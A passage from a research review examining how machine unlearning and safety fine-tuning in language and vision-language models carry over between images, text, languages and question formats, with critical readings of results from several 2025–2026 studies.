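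The asymmetry isn't universal either. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied unlearning of harmful answers instead of facts. In three older models, unlearning transferred more strongly from text to images than from images to text, to a degree that depended on how each model combines the two.

### Did the knowledge survive in PULSE?

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-1.5-13B facts about 100 invented people, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn 50 of them. Each person had five questions about a photograph and five without one. Because the researchers used both kinds for unlearning, their results show which kind is easier to suppress, but don't measure transfer from one to the other.

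| Weights changed | Image questions, people to forget | Text questions, people to forget | Image questions, people to keep | Text questions, people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 78.0 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Projector and language model | 9.6 | 35.2 | 14.8 | 29.2 |
| Language model only | 24.8 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 34.4 |

Accuracy fell much further on image questions than on text questions. Kawakami and colleagues suspect that unlearning may have broken only the link between a face and the model's knowledge about that person, while the knowledge itself remained. The projector converts pictures for the language model. When they left it unchanged, accuracy on image questions ended 15 points higher, while accuracy on text questions hardly differed (last row). Some of the extra forgetting on image questions therefore came from changes to the projector, which supports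 the idea that unlearning damaged the link.

Some unlearning methods deliberately break the link between images and text. A survey by Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, describes unlearning in vision-language models as targeting the components that connect the two while leaving abilities within each intact. A model changed this way could pass an image-based test of forgetting and still answer every text question that gives the subject's name.

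The evidence that the knowledge survived in PULSE is weaker. The published example is a multiple-choice question with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Little knowledge is therefore needed to explain the model's 35.2% on text questions, and its 9.6% on image questions suggests that it often gave no usable answer. The model did just as badly on the people it was supposed to remember, scoring 29.2% on text questions about them. So it seems to have lost most of its ability to answer questions about anyone in the dataset.

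Tests on invented people may also understate how much unlearning real people damages a model. When Kawakami and colleagues made LLaVA unlearn 20 celebrities it already knew, the model lost more than 90% of its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, compared with about 10% at most for invented people. Gentler training can avoid such damage. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed within two points of its original MMBench score after unlearning UNLINK-VL's real subjects with LoRA.

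### The medium in which the model learned the fact

To control how the model learned the facts, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, trained two versions of Gemma-3-4B to name the same 100 invented people, one from pictures and the other from written descriptions. They then made each version unlearn the names, using either pictures or descriptions. Gradient ascent damaged the model too much, so they trained it on wrong names instead. The experiment is therefore partly a test of overwriting.

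When a model unlearned people through the same medium it had learned them from, its accuracy fell by similar proportions on pictures and descriptions. When it unlearned them through the other medium, accuracy fell mostly in that other medium. For example, a model that had learned from pictures and unlearned from descriptions could still name most of the people it had previously been able to name from pictures.

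This explanation loosely fits PULSE but doesn't fit UNLINK-VL. In PULSE, LLaVA learned and unlearned with both images and text, and with the projector left unchanged, its accuracy fell fairly evenly, by 68% on image questions and 57% on text questions. In UNLINK-VL, the models had presumably learned birthplaces and similar facts mostly from text. If the explanation held, unlearning with text would have affected text and image questions about equally, and unlearning with images would have affected only image questions. The results were closer to the reverse.

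The studies also concern different kinds of facts. In Wen and colleagues' study, the answer is the name itself, so the model has to forget only one link, from an appearance to a name. An image question in UNLINK-VL needs two links, from the face to the person and from the person to the birthplace. The model probably learned the first from captioned pictures and the second from text. Researchers could find out which link matters by teaching a model invented birthplaces through one medium at a time and then making it unlearn them in each medium.

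The direction of transfer in UNLINK-VL matches how newly learned facts carry over in Gemma. In a related experiment, Gemma versions that learned names from pictures could give 62% to 68% of them from descriptions, while versions that learned from descriptions could give only about 35% from pictures. Learning and unlearning may both carry over better from pictures than from text, but the two setups are too different to establish that.

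### Reworded and two-step questions

Forgetting is incomplete even when the model unlearns and answers in text alone. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each question. They also wrote questions that require both the forgotten fact and another one, like "In which state is Taylor Swift's birthplace?" The table shows the results for the same NPO run with text.

| Question | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Transfer from direct text questions |
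|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85.1 | 49.8 | – |
| Reworded | 82.0 | 55.6 | 0.78 |
| Two-step | 69.7 | 53.1 | 0.57 |
| Direct, with a picture | 82.6 | 71.0 | 0.34 |

With the other methods and with LoRA, transfer ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 for reworded questions and from 0.47 to 0.59 for two-step questions. Rewording a question therefore removes about a fifth of the effect, far less than replacing the name with a picture does.

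Before unlearning, the model scored 15 points lower on two-step questions than on direct ones, but afterward it scored slightly higher on them. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can recover a fact through reasoning when it fails to state the fact directly. This may be true, but overall accuracies can't show it, because a two-step question can have an easier answer. For example, a model that has forgotten a singer's home town may still guess her country. To test the conclusion, one would have to check whether the model gets a two-step question right when it gets the direct question about the same fact wrong.

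### Why multiple-choice questions resist unlearning

Whether unlearning carries over can depend more on the form of the answer than on the wording of the question. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) made Llama-3-8B unlearn facts about 200 famous people and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Each cell gives the percentage fall for facts to forget, then for facts to keep.

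| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 |
| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 |
| Refusal tuning | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 |
| DPO with refusals | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 |

The last two methods train on plain questions, and their effect shrinks as the test looks less like that training. Much of the effect is also a general tendency to decline, since refusal tuning lowered the probability of answers the model should have kept almost as much as that of answers it was meant to forget. The model can rarely decline on a multiple-choice question because it has to pick a letter.

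Gradient ascent and NPO train on passages and lower the probability of the words in the answer. They work about equally well on plain and fill-in questions, which both need those words. In a multiple-choice question the model writes "A" or "B", and training never made those letters less likely. Ye and colleagues tested this explanation further by asking for the answer spelled out one letter at a time, which changes its tokens but not its content. NPO then reduced the answer's probability by only 17%, compared with 47% when the answer was written normally.

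Guessing makes unlearning look somewhat less effective on multiple-choice questions than it is. The starting score was 71.5%, and if there were four options, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. NPO cut the score by 20% of its starting value, which would be about 30% of the part above chance. That is still well below its effect on plain questions. In Mistral-7B, NPO lowered the multiple-choice score by less than 4%.

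The order of the answer options can affect whether unlearning appears to have worked. In one experiment in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), an unlearned model got some science questions wrong when the options were in their original order. It answered 25% of these questions correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6% for a model retrained without the questions. On a second benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect doesn't always appear.

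A poor multiple-choice score doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning succeeded either. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that some models that no longer chose the right option gave malformed replies to open-ended questions, a sign that unlearning had damaged their ability to answer at all.

### Forgetting a claim or forgetting a question

Scientists sometimes retract a finding after models have learned it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model can forget such a claim or only its answers to particular questions. For each claim, they generated two questions in each of four forms: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether one statement explains another. They split the questions into two sets, used one set to make a model unlearn the claim, and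 tested the model on both.

The table shows OLMo-3-7B's results with GradDiff, the method that Farashah and colleagues used across languages. The scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Source of the claims | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 97.5 → 71.7 | 93.9 → 93.5 | 0.02 |
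| Medical papers | 92.2 → 58.2 | 84.6 → 75.4 | 0.29 |
| Retracted papers | 94.7 → 65.5 | 93.1 → 85.0 | 0.28 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting is largely limited to the questions used for unlearning. This fits the computer science result, but in the other two cases more than a quarter of the effect carried over to other questions. The result for Llama-3-8B was very different. When it unlearned the retracted claims with a version of NPO that also trains on facts to keep, its scores fell from about 88 to 37 on the questions used and to 36 on the others. Its MMLU score also fell from 64.8 to 51.1, so at least part of this apparent transfer is probably general damage to the model.

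The largest contrast is in the true-or-false questions about computer science. After unlearning, OLMo got 67% of those in the training set wrong and none of those in the other set. OLMo may simply have learned to answer "false", which would explain the result without any forgetting tied to the wording. In the published example, the training-set statement gives the claim and the other set's statement contradicts it, so a model that always answered "false" would get the first wrong and the second right. A fairer test would include a true and a false version of every claim in each set.

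This objection applies less to the multiple-choice questions. OLMo got 15% of those used for unlearning wrong and 7% of the others, so unlearning again affected this form least. On 50 open-ended questions, unlearning also made the correct answers less likely, raising the average loss from 1.39 to 2.59. That suggests some forgetting beyond the original forms, but there is no comparison with open-ended questions about claims the model should have kept.

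Paul and colleagues also found that papers with errors in both sets of questions tended to have fewer citations. They suggest that a rarely discussed claim is less firmly learned, so a change aimed at one question also affects the model's answers to others. The model may also have been less accurate about those papers from the start.

### How the training text was worded

If unlearning depends on how firmly and in what form a model stores a fact, the wording of the original training text should also matter. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by training models on the same invented facts in different ways. They trained one version on a single sentence per fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father," another on several paraphrases of each fact, and a third on short biographies that combined each fact with others.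 They then made each version unlearn some of the facts and tested it with new wordings.

The study used gradient ascent and a second method, which trains a copy of the model to overlearn the facts it should forget, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. The normalized score is 0.5 when a model loses the facts it should forget and the facts it should keep at the same rate, and approaches 1 when it loses only the facts it should forget.

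Training on paraphrases made unlearning at least as effective in 44 of 48 comparisons, but the normalized score rose by only about 0.03 on average. Some of the 48 comparisons use an unnormalized score, which favors the model trained on paraphrases because it had learned the facts better before unlearning. An improvement is still plausible, because a model trained on several wordings of a fact may store it in a form that they all share, and changing that form would affect every wording.

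Mixing facts to forget with facts to keep in the same biography had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The score was usually close to 0.5, so the models lost both kinds at nearly the same rate. Unlearning everything about a person raised the score by 0.02 to 0.13, and keeping the biographies but giving each fact its own sentence raised it by 0.09 to 0.14.

These models learned the facts through fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for the main stage of training. If it does, it could help explain why unlearning in UNLINK-VL also damaged facts about related people and things. Models learn about real people from articles that mention many facts together, and a developer asked to remove one of those facts can no longer change how the articles were written.

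## What makes an edit reach more routes?

Researchers have tried three ways to make an edit to a finished model reach more routes. Some train only the parts of the model that several routes share, some train on examples from several routes at once, and some teach the model to apply a change stated in one language to questions in another.

### Training only the shared neurons

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, take the first approach to refusal in vision-language models. Their method works like this:

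1. Run the model in six languages on three kinds of input: a harmful picture with harmless text, a harmless picture with harmful text, and a harmless picture with harmless text.
2. Score each MLP neuron by its average activity times the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. Keep the top 10% in each layer.
3. Drop the neurons that also rank in the top 10% on harmless inputs.
4. Within each language, keep only neurons that remain for both harmful pictures and harmful text.
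5. Of these, keep the ones that English shares with at least one of the other five languages.
6. Fine-tune only these neurons, about 0.03% of the model's weights, on English examples with safe replies.

The training examples are in English and include pictures, so only the transfer between languages is untrained. Five other languages are used to help select the neurons, but Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian are used for neither training nor selection. In these four languages, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 35.2% to 13.0% when the harm was in the picture, and from 21.3% to 8.5% when it was in the text. These are relative reductions of 63% and 60%, compared with 47% and 53% in English. In Llama-3.2-11B and Gemma-3-4B, the reductions in these four languages were also about as large as in English or larger.

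Much of this apparently complete transfer doesn't depend on which neurons are chosen. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of harmful answers across all ten languages after training different weights on English data.

| Weights trained | Share of weights (%) | Harmful picture (%) | Harmful text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | 19.6 |
| All | 100 | 17.7 | 9.3 |
| LoRA | 0.11 | 14.8 | 8.1 |
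| Random neurons in the same layers | 0.03 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
| Shared neurons | 0.03 | 10.0 | 6.9 |

Training randomly chosen neurons produced 55% of the improvement on harmful pictures, and ordinary LoRA training produced 77%. English safety training evidently carries over to pictures fairly well even without selecting specific neurons, as it did to European languages in text models, and selecting them increases the effect.

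### Does this conflict with the search for safety neurons?

Training such a small set of neurons greatly improved refusal of pictures, which is surprising because the earlier search found no compact set behind that refusal.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can have safety neurons that respond to both pictures and text without having any that respond only to pictures. Shi and colleagues keep only the shared neurons, and the earlier search also found that switching off text neurons weakened refusal of pictures.

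The studies also define a safety neuron differently. In the earlier search, a neuron had to change the odds of a refusal by itself. In *One Anchor for All*, it only has to be unusually active on harmful inputs, so thousands of neurons with tiny individual effects could qualify.

Successful training is also weak evidence about what the neurons did before it, since a model can learn to refuse through neurons that previously played no part in refusal. Switching the neurons off is a better test. With the shared neurons off, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 30.7% to 50.4% for pictures and from 19.6% to 51.0% for text, while its scores on two tests of general ability changed by less than a point. Switching off random neurons changed the harmful rates by at most 2.4 points. However, most random neurons are less active than the shared ones, so switching them off disturbs the model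 less. Control neurons with similar activity would make a fairer comparison.

Both studies include Qwen3-VL-8B, so researchers could settle the question in one model. Step 4 discards neurons that respond to harmful pictures but not to harmful text. If switching those off together weakened refusal of pictures on new datasets, and switching off equally active control neurons did not, the model would have separate safety neurons for pictures after all. Switching off the shared neurons a few at a time would show whether refusal depends on a small group of them or is spread across many. A steep fall in refusal after the first hundred would point to a small group. A slow decline seems more likely, because the earlier search probably missed many neurons with small effects.

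### Pathways and layers

*Who Bridges Safety?* looks for connected neurons in text-only models, because neurons work together across layers. It links two safety neurons in neighboring layers if they tend to be active together more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if resetting the first to its usual value on harmless requests changes the second. Training then updates only the neurons on the English pathways, less than 1% of the weights, using harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. Gemma-2-9B's rate of harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 2.3% on a set of harmful requests in five languages.

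The links may contribute little. Training all of Gemma's safety neurons, linked or not, brought the rate down to 2.9%. In a wider test with 12 languages, training random pathways of the same size gave only 16% of the improvement in Gemma but 85% of it in Llama-3.1-8B. Picking the right neurons evidently helps much more in some models than in others.

A simpler option is to choose a whole layer to edit. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) measure how similarly each layer represents the same content in different languages and how strongly its activations cluster by language. They look for layers with above-average similarity and little clustering, which in Llama-3.1-8B are layers 8 to 23 of 32. They then change only layer 9, using an unlearning method called RMU. It pushes the layer's activations on the material to be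 forgotten toward a fixed random vector and keeps its activations on other material close to their original values.

To test this, they fine-tuned the model on school chemistry, history and law questions in several languages. They then erased the chemistry using only English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows average accuracy in German, French, Hindi and Italian, which the unlearning never used.

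| Layer changed | Chemistry, to forget (%) | History and law, to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 31.8 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 71.5 | 51.5 |

Changing layer 2 erased the chemistry but also ruined nearly everything else in these four languages, probably because the training protected early processing only in the other three. Changing layer 30 came too late to have any effect. The middle layers worked well, and layer 16 did better than the layer the method had picked. Erasure is also easier than a knowledge edit, because it only has to disrupt the old answer, while an edit has to push activations in the direction that produces a particular new one. Aligned representations didn't reliably help with knowledge edits.

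The method is better described as suppressing the model's chemistry knowledge than as removing it. Li and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone, because the logit lens no longer finds the correct answers in intermediate layers. But the method leaves 31 of the 32 layers unchanged, so whatever they store about chemistry is still there, and the scrambled activations from the other layer may stop the model from using it. The near-zero scores also fit suppression, because a model that knew no chemistry would still guess about a quarter of the questions correctly if they kept their usual four options.

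The choice of layer also mattered less with SimNPO, an unlearning method that is a variant of NPO. Over all seven languages, using SimNPO on an early layer left accuracy at 0.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on history and law, compared with 0% and 58.6% for layer 9. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using RMU on the recommended layer left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%.

The location of an edit also matters for pictures. Balaji and colleagues used harmful pictures to make three vision-language models unlearn harmful answers, changing one component at a time. The unlearning carried over to typed requests when they changed the language model, which both routes pass through, but not when they changed the vision encoder or the layers that connect it to the language model.

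### Training on several languages

A developer can include more routes in the training data instead of relying on shared parts. The pathway study compared training on English examples alone with training on English examples plus translations. For Gemma-2-9B, English alone lowered the rate of harmful answers from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the translations lowered it to 2.3%, so English alone gave 84% of the improvement.

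Gemma also improved in languages left out of the training. The researchers left out five languages, one at a time, and tested the model on each. These are the percentages of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Language left out | Before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| Korean | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Hungarian | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Afrikaans | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Bengali | 13.0 | 7.3 |

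For Korean, the relative reduction was 81%, not far below the 89% in the main experiment, where Korean was part of the training. For Bengali, it was 44%, compared with 80% in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different starting rates, but Bengali seems to need its own examples more than Korean does.

A method called MLC, which trains a model to respond consistently to translations of the same request, gives similar evidence. Shi and colleagues trained models with it on six languages and tested them on four others. With harmful pictures, the rate of harmful answers fell from 30.5% to 5.4% in Gemma-3-4B but only from 35.2% to 24.1% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Their own method did better in both models with English examples alone, though it had used the other languages to select neurons.

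### Mixing pictures and text

A vision-language model can be trained to unlearn something using pictures, text or both. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made several versions of each harmful example, including the original picture with its question and a text version with a caption in place of the picture. They used NPO to make LLaVA-1.5-7B unlearn its harmful answers. The table shows how often the model then refused or gave an irrelevant answer.

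| Examples used for unlearning | Harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 with pictures | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| 500 with pictures, 500 text-only | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 text-only | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| 500 with pictures, 1,000 text-only | 97.5 | 35.1 |

Training on text alone worked better on requests with pictures than training with pictures did. This fits the strong transfer from text to pictures that Balaji and colleagues found for harmful answers. But for facts about real people, unlearning with text barely carried over to pictures.

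The mixture in the last row worked best by far, but it had 50% more examples. Among the three sets of 1,000 examples, the mixture did better than pictures but worse than text, so these results don't show that mixing is better than using text alone. A second experiment, on judging how harmful memes about COVID are, gives better evidence that mixing helps. A mixture of 200 examples lowered accuracy on the memes the model was meant to forget to 22.7%, compared with 71.4% for 250 text examples and 81.0% for 250 examples of pictures with text. The mixture also did more damage, leaving 68.8% accuracy on the memes the model was meant to keep, compared with 74.6% for text and 77.8% for pictures with text.

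Yao and colleagues then used the model's gradients to choose which examples to convert to text. They calculated how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in each picture's pixels, and replaced the picture with a caption in the half of the examples with the strongest response. The model then refused or deflected 97.6% of harmful requests and 30.5% of harmless ones. Converting a random three quarters of the examples did almost as well, at 96.1% and 31.4%, so careful selection isn't essential.

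Another option is to use the second route only to choose which parts of the model to train. Balaji and colleagues trained models to unlearn harmful answers using pictures alone, but first used a small set of typed requests to find the parts where training on pictures would most affect text. They trained only the top 30% or 50% of these parts. According to the classifier Llama Guard, harmful answers to typed requests fell from 13.9% with ordinary unlearning to 1.4% with this method in LLaVA-1.5, and from 9.7% to zero in IDEFICS.

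The LLaVA result is a drop from ten harmful answers to one across 72 test requests. Llama Guard also missed about three quarters of the unsafe answers that people found after unlearning. A cruder measure, which counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a failure, rose in LLaVA from 40.3% to 43.1%. The best share of the model to train also varied by route. Training 30% of InstructBLIP worked well on typed requests, but when harmful text was shown as an image, 63.5% of replies lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 57.7% after ordinary unlearning.

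### Teaching a model to apply changes across languages

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* trains Llama 2 Chat 7B to use a fact stated in one language when it answers a question in another. The method doesn't involve finding a better place to store a new fact.

In the first stage, the researchers fine-tune the model on prompts that contain a new fact and a question. A prompt might state in English that the Space Needle is in Paris, then ask in Chinese where it is, and the model has to answer with the Chinese name for Paris. Other prompts ask about something the new fact doesn't affect, and the model has to give its usual answer. After this stage, the model still sometimes replies in the wrong language or writes a date in the English style. In the second stage, the researchers collect these flawed answers and train the model to prefer the correct versions, using a method similar to DPO.

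Each new fact then has to be in the prompt, and when there are many, a search step finds the relevant one. The model's weights don't change with each fact, so there is no edit unless the prompt states it. The skill of applying a stated change is therefore what carries over between languages.

The table compares this method with ROME and LTE. LTE is an earlier method that also trains a model to use facts in the prompt, but without cross-language examples. The scores, out of 100, measure how much the answers overlap with the correct ones.

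| Fact stated in → question in | ROME | LTE | *Edit Once* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 96.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| English → Chinese | 49.9 | 76.9 | 94.8 |
| Chinese → English | 44.1 | 64.6 | 93.5 |
| Chinese → Chinese | 72.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

LTE could answer in Chinese when the fact was also in Chinese, so the improvement in Chinese answers when the fact was in English comes from practice in moving between the languages. Most of that improvement came from the first stage. With facts stated in English, the average score across several measures rose from 62.4 to 88.1 after that stage and to 91.0 after both.

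The method also did well when facts were stated in English and tested in 12 languages. In Thai, for example, it scored 89.7, compared with 62.0 for LTE and 35.4 for ROME. The paper describes a training set in English and Chinese. If the model trained on that set also took this test, it had learned a skill that extends to languages outside its training, which would be the widest transfer of any method here.

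### What wider reach costs

The most common side effect of stronger refusal is refusing harmless requests. After the shared-neuron training, Gemma-3-4B refused 20 of 218 harmless requests, up from 4, while Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals fell from 15 to 14. Pathway training raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B but lowered them slightly in Gemma and Llama. The side effect was much larger in the unlearning experiments with mixed media, where the most effective mixture more than tripled the share of harmless requests that the model refused or answered irrelevantly. Because irrelevant answers count as successes on harmful requests, some of the 97.5% success rate in those experiments may also reflect damage to the model.

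Unlearning can also remove related knowledge, as it did with the COVID memes. Even the well-placed change to layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on history and law from 58% to 49% in German and from 84% to 77% in English.

Knowledge edits can change the answers to unrelated questions. The method in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* scored 90.2 out of 100 for leaving answers to unrelated English questions unchanged, compared with 98.0 for ROME. When the researchers removed the training examples with questions the edit should not affect, the score fell to 70.7, though the new facts carried over to Chinese almost as well as before. The model had learned to use the fact in the prompt even when it was irrelevant. These examples are therefore as important as the ones that teach the model to carry a fact across languages.

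### Forgetting a face but not the person

Sometimes an edit shouldn't carry over. A developer might want a model to stop identifying a politician from photographs but still answer questions that name the politician. In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning in vision-language models should normally aim for this.

Their method decides separately for each weight $\theta_i$ whether unlearning may change it. It compares how strongly the weight affects the loss on two sets of questions:

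$$m_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \frac{\left(\partial L_{\text{forget}}/\partial \theta_i\right)^2}{\left(\partial L_{\text{keep}}/\partial \theta_i\right)^2} \ge 1, \quad \text{otherwise } m_i = 0$$

The forget set contains questions about pictures of the people to forget. The keep set contains text questions about those people, along with questions about others. Gradient ascent on the forget set changes only the weights with $m_i = 1$, which matter at least as much for recognizing the faces as for answering the questions in the keep set.

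The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on a set of invented authors. The text scores measure overlap with the correct answers and have a maximum of 1.

| Method | Picture questions, people to forget (%) | Text questions, people to forget | Picture questions, people to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 0.367 | 54.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 57.4 | 0.153 | 52.4 |
| NPO | 40.4 | 0.285 | 38.6 |
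| MMUnlearner | 36.2 | 0.348 | 46.6 |

Gradient ascent used only picture questions, yet it removed 58% of the text score and only 9% of the accuracy on pictures. MMUnlearner removed 43% of the accuracy on pictures and 5% of the text score, but it also lowered recognition by 7.4 points for people the model should have kept. Qwen2-VL-7B had no such loss and its text score rose slightly, but it forgot less, as accuracy on the pictures to forget fell only from 67.0% to 50.0%.

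Huo and colleagues' method uses text questions about the people the model should forget, which the other methods don't use during unlearning. Some of its advantage may come from this extra information rather than from selecting weights. Adding the same text questions to the retain set for NPO would show how much of the advantage comes from the questions.
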